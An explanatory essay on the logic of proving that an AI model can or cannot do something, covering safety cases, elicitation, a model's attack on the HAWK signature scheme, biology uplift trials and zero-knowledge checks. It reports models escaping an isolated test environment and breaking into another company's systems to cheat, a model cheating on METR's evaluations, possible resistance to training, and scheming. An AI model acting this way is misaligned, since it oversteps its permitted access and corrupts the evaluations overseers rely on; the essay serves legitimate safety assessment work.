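# Proving that an AI model can do something and proving that it cannot

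## What it means to say that a model can or cannot do something

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. It does not come with a list of its skills, so developers and outside assessors test it to find out what it can do. Some of the abilities they test for are dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw in other software to break into it). They can then make an ability claim, that at least one available method gets the model to do a task at a stated success rate, or an inability claim, that no available method does.

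A single success can prove that a model can do something. For example, if a model writes an exploit and an assessor runs it and gains access, the model can write exploits of at least that kind. Logicians call such a concrete instance a witness. By contrast, the claim that a model cannot do something is a universal negative, a statement that nothing in some range has a certain property. A failed attempt rules out only one item in that range.

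### The two claims written out

Take a fixed model and a task X. Let E be the set of methods for getting the model to do X. A method might be a particular prompt, a prompt together with some software tools, or a month of extra training. For each method e in E, write s(e) for the share of attempts that succeed when somebody uses e, and let t be the success rate that matters. Then:

- The model can do X: ∃ e ∈ E such that s(e) ≥ t. (Some method in E reaches the rate t.)
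- The model cannot do X: ∀ e ∈ E, s(e) < t. (Every method in E falls short of it.)

The two statements contradict each other, so for a given X, E and t exactly one of them is true, even if nobody knows which. Both are about the best success rate that any method in E achieves. Measuring one method's success rate shows that the best rate is at least that high, but does not by itself set an upper limit.

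"Cannot" also differs from "does not". Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives the example of a person facing a locked door, who is unable to enter, not just unwilling. A model's refusal to write an exploit shows only that it did not write one on that occasion. Wang uses coalition logic, a formal theory of what groups of agents can bring about no matter what everyone else does, and defines inability as simply the negation of ability. Several of the laws that follow from this definition also apply to AI models.

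### Whose ability, how often, and when

The contents of E depend on who is using the model. A person with a chat window can do little besides write prompts. A team of security specialists can give the model tools, run it thousands of times, and write a scaffold, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results of each step into the next. A state can do all of this on a larger scale. If it also has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it can retrain the model for the task. The claim "This model cannot write a working exploit" may therefore be true when the person at the chat window uses the model and false when the state does, even though the model is the same.

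Wang proves that if a larger coalition cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller coalition within it can. So if a state cannot do something, neither can a lone user whose methods the state also has. But a smaller coalition's inability does not imply a larger one's, even if each member of the larger coalition is unable to ensure the outcome alone. Wang gives a case in which neither of two agents can secure the outcome alone, but both together can. The same may be true of an amateur and a model.

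When the model acts by itself, E no longer includes human experts, but it may include access that no outsider has if the model is running inside its developer's own systems. So even if well-equipped outsiders fail to do something with the model, that does not show that the model would fail to do it by itself there.

E also needs an upper limit. With unlimited retraining, almost any model could learn to do almost anything, and if a human expert wrote the exploit, the success would not be evidence of the model's ability. Somebody has to decide how much training and human help still count as drawing out an ability rather than creating it or substituting for it.

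The threshold t matters just as much. Coalition logic sets it at its maximum, since "can" there means a guaranteed result. Wang uses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. That player cannot guarantee a win and so counts as unable to win, yet would win half the time by tossing the coin. Success half the time is enough for an attacker, and far lower rates can be enough too. If one attempt in a hundred yields a working exploit, and the attempts are independent, then 300 attempts yield at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who can test each attempt in private therefore has about a 95% chance of success, while one who sets off an alarm at the first failure has only a 1% chance. Showing that a model cannot reach a 1% success rate also shows that it cannot reach 50%, but showing that it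 cannot reach 50% does not rule out lower rates.

People keep inventing prompts, tools and training techniques, many of which work on old models as well as new ones. For a given model and task, a proven claim of ability therefore stays true, but a true claim of inability can become false within months.

### Elicitation, safety cases and debate

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. In the notation above, it is the search through E for a method with a high s(e). Assessors who do it badly will find a low s(e) and may mistake it for the model's limit.

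Such numbers count most in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice would work for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then whoever makes the decision, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator, receives it. A case has to state objectives that define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's sketch of a case, risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The case also needs arguments that the system meets the objectives, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold.

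The sketch rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument appeals to developers because, if it is sound, they do not need to show that the model's refusals are hard to get around or that the model would not try to do damage. If it fails, the developer has to defend the release on those grounds, which Buhl and colleagues expect to require safety techniques that did not exist when they wrote. A mistaken inability claim can therefore put a dangerous model into use without the necessary safeguards, and a developer who has published the weights cannot withdraw them. The inability argument is also valid only for a limited time. It allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power used for pre-training, the first and largest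 stage of training. Once actual progress and additional training use up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Researchers hope that a judge who would never find the flaw in an argument on their own can still recognise it when an opponent points it out. They are interested in using debate to assess models because the people doing the assessment may know less about the task than the model does.

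### Proving a negative

Some negative claims can be proved, despite the common saying that one cannot prove a negative. Checking five numbers proves that there is no prime between 23 and 29. Checking every fraction to show that none has a square of 2 would never end, but a short argument from the definition of a fraction covers them all. The difficulty in proving a negative comes from having to cover every case, rather than from the negation itself. "Every bridge in the county will bear forty tonnes" contains no negation and is harder to establish than "there is no milk in the fridge". A universal claim, negative or not, is provable if its range is finite and somebody has searched it, or if the range has an exact definition from which a proof can start.

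A large example came from mathematics in the autumn of 2026. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When his method is applied to blocks within larger matrices, the work grows by a factor of seven each time n doubles, which gives about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

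Claims in this field that a model can do something usually come with a witness, an example that others can check. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes one from 2025. Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's trick applied twice needs 49. Anyone can multiply out the brackets and see that it works. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This proof contained no witness, because it showed that algorithms this fast exist without constructing one. At the end of the month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm, a fixed recipe for blocks that can be applied repeatedly, like Strassen's.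 Its exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes, but the constants involved are so large that nobody would run it.

Before October, decades of refinements to the leading technique for multiplying matrices had stalled at an exponent near 2.37, which turned out to be a limit of the technique and not of the problem. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, then broke the October proof into five kinds of ingredient and four rules for combining them, and proved that no combination, however long, gets below 9/4. This is a strong negative result, but as Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it applies only to that method and does not rule out better algorithms of other kinds.

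OpenAI's proof of 24 November closed the gap by showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4. It starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Maier explains that such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, one that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources these networks need. Enough rounds of compression would push them below that minimum, which is impossible. This rules out every such algorithm without examining algorithms one by one.

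It does not need that because E has an exact definition. The computer-checked version, written in the proof language Lean, covers programs that consist of constants, inputs, additions, subtractions and multiplications, and whose output equals the matrix product exactly. Each operation counts as one unit. This version does not cover programs that return a good approximation or use division, though OpenAI's manuscript also treats division, and Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems. Anyone can therefore tell what the theorem rules out. The negative half was still far harder to prove than the positive half. For half a century, the best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², which have no effect on the exponent. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any exponent above 2 than by the particular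 value.

Most of this is missing for a trained model. Nobody can define exactly the set of all prompts, tools, scaffolds, training runs and helpful humans that might get it to perform a task. One can define a smaller set exactly, such as all prompts of twenty tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ such prompts, too many to ever search in full. Proof by contradiction is also unavailable, because the assumption that some prompt makes the model write a working exploit conflicts with no known theorem about the model. The developer has all the weights, but there is no theory for working out from them how well the model could write exploits at its best.

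### Ninety-nine strategies

Suppose assessors want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network, and specialists know of 99 strategies it could try. If the model succeeds with one strategy often enough to matter, it can break in, whatever the results of the other 98. To conclude that it cannot, the assessors must see all 99 fail and have a reason to think the list is complete.

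Completeness requires covering combinations of strategies as well as individual ones, because two strategies that fail separately can work in sequence, as when one obtains a password and the other uses it. Ninety-nine strategies form about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations, even if order is ignored. Amanov and colleagues had a proof that covered every combination of their ingredients, but the assessors have results only for the combinations they tried. There may also be a hundredth strategy that none of the specialists has thought of, and a model better than they are at this kind of work might find it.

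## Proving ability by showing it

By June 2026 an AI model had found a strategy for attacking HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that the specialists had missed. Such a scheme gives each user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Anyone who works out the secret key can forge its owner's signature. An international team designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates left in a search by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for new signature standards. Experts had been reviewing it for two years.

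HAWK hides the secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of this lattice could halve the scheme's strength, measured in bits. Nobody had established whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview did. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, reading published research and running calculations, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy took up the key idea but dropped it as unworkable, and a second copy made it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

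Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The next day, according to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process. Simple repairs, such as doubling the size of the parameters, would have made the scheme uncompetitive.

### Why one success is enough

The attack is a program that takes a HAWK public key and computes a secret key that works as well as the original. To check it, a judge creates a new pair of keys and gives the program only the public one. The program takes about four hours on a large server. The judge then signs a message with the computed key and checks whether HAWK's official software accepts the signature. The judge needs no knowledge of lattices, and a program that did not work would have practically no chance of passing, because there are far too many possible keys to guess.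 Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper on the attack, that they ran the program on two public keys and that every attempt succeeded.

If Anthropic set the model the same problem a hundred more times and it found no attack, the program would still recover keys. The failures would lower the estimate of how often the model finds such an attack, but they could not show that it never does.

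A successful demonstration proves ability even if earlier attempts failed. In a second project, Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. The model ended its first runs by writing that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible. After more prodding of this kind, which included hardly any cryptography, the model produced an attack that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

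Checking a result can also take a lot of work, as it did with the AES attack. The attack would require about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run it from start to finish, and a judge has to follow the mathematics instead. The model developed the attack in about a week. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

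### What can spoil a demonstration

A checked witness makes it almost certain that somebody or something did this task in this setting, but people usually want to conclude more than that. HAWK's official software can confirm that a recovered key works, but not who found the attack. The claim that the model can find such attacks therefore also depends on the record of how the attack program came about.

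It is unclear how much of the work people did. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks came very close and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. However, Straznickas and Weis write that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. Together, these accounts support the claim that the model can complete a line of attack that experts had started, given the published literature and a non-specialist to manage the project. They do not establish whether it could have started one itself. The more moderate claim is still serious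 enough for a safety assessment, since attackers can read the literature too.

A model may also have seen the answer in training and be reciting it. That cannot explain the HAWK result, because nobody had published an attack of this strength. Recitation is a more serious concern for exam-style tests whose questions and answers have been on the internet for years. Even then, it mainly undermines conclusions about unfamiliar problems, because a model that recites somebody else's working exploit still gives its user a working exploit.

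Cheating is harder to deal with, because the model reaches the goal in a way the test was not meant to allow. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems for information that helped them cheat. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of the skill under test, although the break-in is evidence of hacking ability. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR would not treat its figures for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a "robust measurement" of what the model could do, because the model had cheated so much. The HAWK check is harder to cheat on, provided that the judge keeps the original secret key off the machine that runs the program.

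A success may also be luck. A method that works only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten attempts rule out rates below about 74%. Luck matters less when a success produces something reusable. An attacker needs to find the HAWK attack only once and can then run the program on other keys of the same size, whereas a model that tricks one employee into revealing a password has to succeed again with the next.

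Selection is also a problem. Anthropic tried the model on several ciphers and describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it has found. The gains against some other targets were less than tenfold. We therefore can't infer from the HAWK result alone how often the model would succeed against a cipher picked at random. A set of tasks fixed in advance is better for estimating that rate. One such set, CryptanalysisBench, has 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the second tier.

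The last difficulty is judging from a test what a model can do in the real world. The program works on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge. For the two sizes meant for real use, the estimated work falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is still far beyond any attacker. A mathematical proof that covers all the sizes links the small version to the large ones, but most demonstrations come with no such proof. If a model breaks into a practice network, assessors still have to judge whether it would break into a real one, where defenders may notice and respond. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. It adds that how easily a skill leads to actual harm depends on what the attacker already has, such as money, materials and trained staff.

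### When the demonstration would be the harm

Breaking HAWK was safe because nobody was using it. But assessors cannot safely test whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus by letting an amateur make one, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the real one. Because laboratory work needs a person to carry it out, they often test people and the model together. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and compare the results. The group without the model shows how much people can do by themselves, which in the HAWK case has to be judged from the record.

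*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

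Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Its success rate in growing cells was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling.

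Four people succeeded with AI, but five in the comparison group succeeded without it, so the four successes do not show that the models made the difference. Without the comparison group, they would have looked like evidence that the models did. The trial also does not rule out that the models could help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

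The trial measured the participants' skill with the models as well as the models' own ability. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors warns that such conditions may understate what a model can do once people have learned to use it. An average over novices is also a poor guide to what the most capable user could do, and one such user may be enough to cause harm. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

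Trials done entirely on a computer tend to find larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. However, the two trials' figures are not directly comparable, because one counted correct answers and the other counted finished laboratory tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that results also depend on who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which tasks the researchers choose.

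Developers under time pressure may choose a shorter trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which a small group of novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They used either the new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This comparison tests whether Beam helps more than a rival model, not whether it helps at all. The trial covered only one virus, and the result was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have shown only that Beam helps people write better plans.

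### Checking a dangerous witness without seeing it

If a model produced a dangerous witness, such as the design of a harmful molecule, giving it to judges would spread it. For some witnesses, it is possible to prove possession without revealing them. For example, someone who has recovered a HAWK key can prove it by signing a message the judge chooses, without showing the key or the program that found it. A stricter method is the zero-knowledge proof, in which the judge learns only that a claim is true. Under standard assumptions, such proofs exist for any claim that a computer can check quickly once it has the witness.

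A computer alone cannot check what a molecule does, because somebody has to test it in a laboratory. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls an outside source of answers like this an oracle. For example, a company may want to convince a business partner that a secret drug candidate works. The paper proves that, in general, the judge cannot check such a claim without learning the secret. The same difficulty would arise with a harmful molecule.

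Their argument uses a large table with a row for each candidate molecule and a column for each laboratory test. A zero means that the molecule passed the test. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the witness is that row's name. With 20 tests the table has 2²⁰ rows, about a million, and each further test doubles that. The entries are random, like coin tosses, so the table may or may not contain an all-zero row. Anyone who knows the right row can confirm it with 20 look-ups, one per test, but finding it by search is hopeless once the table is large enough.

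Suppose one table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false, and a second table is the same except that one row, chosen at random, has been filled with zeros, so the claim is true. A fraud who has the first table can pretend it is the second and send the judge the same messages an honest person would send. If the judge never checks the row that differs, the laboratory's answers are also the same in both cases, so the judge must reach the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. A reliable judge therefore has to check that row. To do so, the judge must submit the row's molecule to the laboratory, and so must know what the molecule is.

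Giving the judge much more time does not help, and neither does a weaker standard of secrecy that lets the judge learn part of the witness but not all of it. However, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every claim of this kind. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, unlike random entries in a table, so a private check may be possible in particular cases, but somebody would have to devise each one.

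Debate can make checks that rely on an oracle take less work, but it does not make them private. If both AI systems know the molecule, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the other system and the judge can pool what they see, which puts them in the same position as a single judge.

Chiesa and colleagues also show that the obstacle disappears if the oracle signs its answers. The laboratory digitally signs each result together with the molecule tested. The judge could then verify the results without contacting the laboratory, but the signed record would reveal the molecule. So the person making the claim keeps the record private and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they have a molecule and a record showing that it passed every test, with a valid signature on each result. A computer can check these conditions from the record alone, so the standard methods work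 again.

The judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key secret. The laboratory also sees the molecule, and if the witness were a pathogen, someone would still have to run the dangerous tests. The proof also would not show that a model had designed the molecule. As with HAWK, evidence of that would have to come from the record of how the work was done.

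## How a safety case argues that a model is not able

Before releasing a model, a developer often has to argue that it lacks a dangerous ability. The developer must reason from a limited number of failed tests to the conclusion that every method of getting the model to show that ability would fail.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of this argument. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant, who could not take the diamond even if nobody guarded it. The argument is likewise meant to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it.

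### The six premises

A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, first lists ways the model could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins that a model should fail if it is too weak to cause the real harm. The full argument has six premises, most of which contain a universal negative of their own.

| Premise | Universal negative it contains | What would refute it |
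|---|---|---|
| The red team has found strategies by which the model, or people using it, could cause the harm. | None. It requires only that the list has some entries. | Proof that the listed strategies could not cause the harm |
| A model has to be able to do the proxy tasks in order to carry out those strategies. | No model that fails the tasks can carry out the strategies. | A model that fails the tasks but carries out a strategy anyway |
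| The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them. | None, if it covers only the attempts that assessors made. | A checked success at the rate that matters |
| That training reliably draws out the model's ability at the tasks. | No such ability stays hidden after the training. | A prompt, tool or training method that gets the model through a task it had failed |
| The model will remain unable for as long as it is in use. | Nothing that it learns, and no change that people make to it, will give it the ability. | A later success with a new scaffold or after more training |
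| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the model and its users. | Nobody, including the model, will find a workable strategy that the red team missed. | An attack by a route that is not on the list |

Assessors can check from their own records whether the model failed the tasks. To conclude from those failures that the model is not able, they have to defend four universal claims, each of which a single counterexample would refute.

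The link between proxy task and harm has to be strict. If models that do well at the task only tend to be more dangerous, there can be exceptions, and one exception can do the damage. Yet developers often claim only a tendency. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes tasks that its researchers believe are "closely correlated" with the abilities needed for severe harm. The link can also fail in one of Clymer and colleagues' own examples. To test whether a model could support itself by earning money online, they suggest checking whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. A model that fails, perhaps because the site is good at blocking bots, might still earn money somewhere else.

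Easier proxy tasks make failure more informative, because a model that cannot do something much simpler than the harm is unlikely to manage the harm itself. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) therefore advise developers who notice they have picked a particularly hard task to replace it with an easier one. Easier tasks also produce false alarms, since harmless models will pass them too.

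For the extra training, Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which people do the task and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries, and its failure is weaker evidence of inability. But supervised fine-tuning can also miss an ability. The model's best way of doing the task may differ from the one people demonstrated, there may be too few demonstrations, or the training may go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet understand well when the method was reliable.

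They also accept that a red team will always miss some strategies, and ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive". Developers can estimate the identity, resources and motivation of human attackers. When the attacker is the model itself, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it can plan. But saying that a model plans too poorly to find what the red team missed is another inability claim, which would need its own proxy tasks and red team. In the attack on HAWK, a model did find a strategy that specialists had missed in two years of review.

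### One path through the cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turned this outline into a detailed template for safety cases about cyberattacks. The template is a tree of claims, with test results near the bottom. The broadest claim, at the top, is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below it, the tree divides attacks into novel ones and conventional ones, which resemble past attacks and can be tested for.

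The conventional branch contains several risk models, each naming a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the threat actor is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit security vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

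The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding vulnerabilities, for instance by identifying the faulty file and then the faulty lines in it, and the other tests exploiting them. To know which scores matter, assessors need to measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search to help them.

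The assessors then choose evaluation settings. They might run an uplift trial or turn the model into an agent that attempts the challenges alone or with some human help. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing agents as well as people, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

Suppose that apprentices typically solve 20 of 50 challenges and the model, working as an agent with occasional hints, solves 12. The developer would then reason upwards through the tree:

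1. The model scored below the apprentice level and the assessors drew out its full ability, so it cannot do these tasks at that level.
2. The tasks and scores are a good guide to real attacks, so the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at attacking infrastructure in this way.
3. The same holds for the other risk models on the list, and the list covers everything that matters, so conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.
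4. The developer will notice and stop any novel attacks in time, so there is no unacceptable cyber risk overall.

Suppose that the non-expert has the model write a convincing message to a maintenance contractor, who replies with a password. The attacker is then inside the power company's network without ever having looked for a vulnerability, even though every result from the capture-the-flag challenges is still correct. Goemans and colleagues mention such tailored deception, known as spear phishing, as a separate way of doing harm, so a careful developer would add a risk model for it and test that too.

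Even with that addition, the tests could miss attacks that combine skills. The password might give access to an old computer with a flaw as simple as those in the 12 challenges that the model solved. The model could then score below the danger levels for both phishing and exploits, yet do each well enough for the whole attack to work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that combined scores may not reflect the full range of real-world ability, because skills can interact. They list this among the template's defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

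A safety case can shorten its list of risk models by concentrating on the easiest attacks. If a model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones either. This is reasonable as long as attacks that are easier for people are also easier for models. But a model might fail at a step that any apprentice can do and still succeed at one that few experts can.

The template therefore needs an extra claim at several levels that nothing is missing. One of these claims is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. Goemans and colleagues suggest using experts and outside reviewers to support the claims about the list of risk models and the choice of evaluation settings. They leave as assumptions, without evidence, the claims that assessors have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important reason why a test might understate the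 model's ability. They say uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

Novel attacks are even harder to deal with, because nobody can design a test for them in advance. The template instead relies on the developer to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the argument depends on how quickly the developer can react, not on what the model can do. Harm may occur before the developer responds, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product.

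Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence this part of the template would need. They analyzed a small fragment, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so someone 95% sure of each part can be only about 70% sure of the claim (0.95⁷). Being 95% sure of the claim requires being about 99.3% sure of each part. The complete case has many more parts. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that anybody could justify such high figures for claims that depend on future events.

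### Limits that make the claim manageable

Developers can make their task easier by narrowing the claim. They can exclude large groups of methods for using a model, even without exactly defining the full set of methods.

A developer can make inability easier to argue by restricting how people use the model. If users can reach it only through a website, they cannot alter its weights, so the developer can leave out every attack that depends on retraining, provided the weights are secure against theft. But Clymer and colleagues reserve "inability" for models that would be harmless even without restrictions, and use "control" for arguments that depend on restrictions. By their definitions, a claim of inability that relies on restricted access is partly a control argument.

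The developer can also name the attackers whom the claim covers. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers but want the best available methods, including fine-tuning, for sophisticated ones. Even the best available methods may not match what states could do, because states might have secret collections of vulnerabilities that would make better training data than the assessors have. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what potential attackers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

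A safety margin is the distance between what the model can do and the level at which it would become dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. Even for GPT-2, a 2019 model so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, they find it hard to rule out all future improvements in scaffolding. In the invented example above, the model is eight challenges short of the apprentice level. If better tools let it solve five more challenges a year, the margin lasts about 19 months, but a new technique that adds ten at once would eliminate it immediately.

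The size of the margin depends on a forecast, and developers have explained little about how they make theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for how it accounts for later improvements. The company mentioned a "safety buffer" but did not say which improvements it had considered or how it had checked that the buffer was wide enough.

Repeated testing reduces the need for long forecasts, because each claim only has to hold until the next test. It protects people only if the developer can still withdraw the model after a bad result.

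### When the weights are public

Publishing the weights removes most of these limits. Anybody can retrain the model, including states and people the developer never considered. If a later test shows that the model has become dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it, so the safety margin has to last as long as anybody keeps a copy. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a release needs more foresight than one for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

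OpenAI made an inability argument for a public release in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should cover a "reasonable range" of ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to cover that range. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They then retrained the larger model as such an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was generally weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

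This is much better evidence than tests of the model as released, which mainly show how often it refuses. But it covers only one kind of attacker and the training methods of 2025. It also assumes that OpenAI judged o3 correctly. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, the fact that the model is weaker than o3 is less reassuring.

OpenAI's second argument was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had, because on most of the biology tests some other public model scored about as well. That could be true even if all of these models were dangerous, so the argument does not require showing that gpt-oss lacks dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and therefore overestimated the added risk.

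*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of training among its research priorities for cyber misuse. Researchers would deliberately retrain public models to cause harm, to see what they could do.

### Newer kinds of case

Some recent safety cases are meant to work without a list of strategies. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rely on tests of the dangerous action or something close to it, from indirect ones, which are meant to show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. For example, a model that cannot work out what people believe may be unable to manipulate them, whatever strategy it tries. An indirect argument resembles a mathematical impossibility proof, because one missing requirement excludes every strategy that depends on it. But the developer has to show that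 the skill is necessary.

Google DeepMind argued indirectly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

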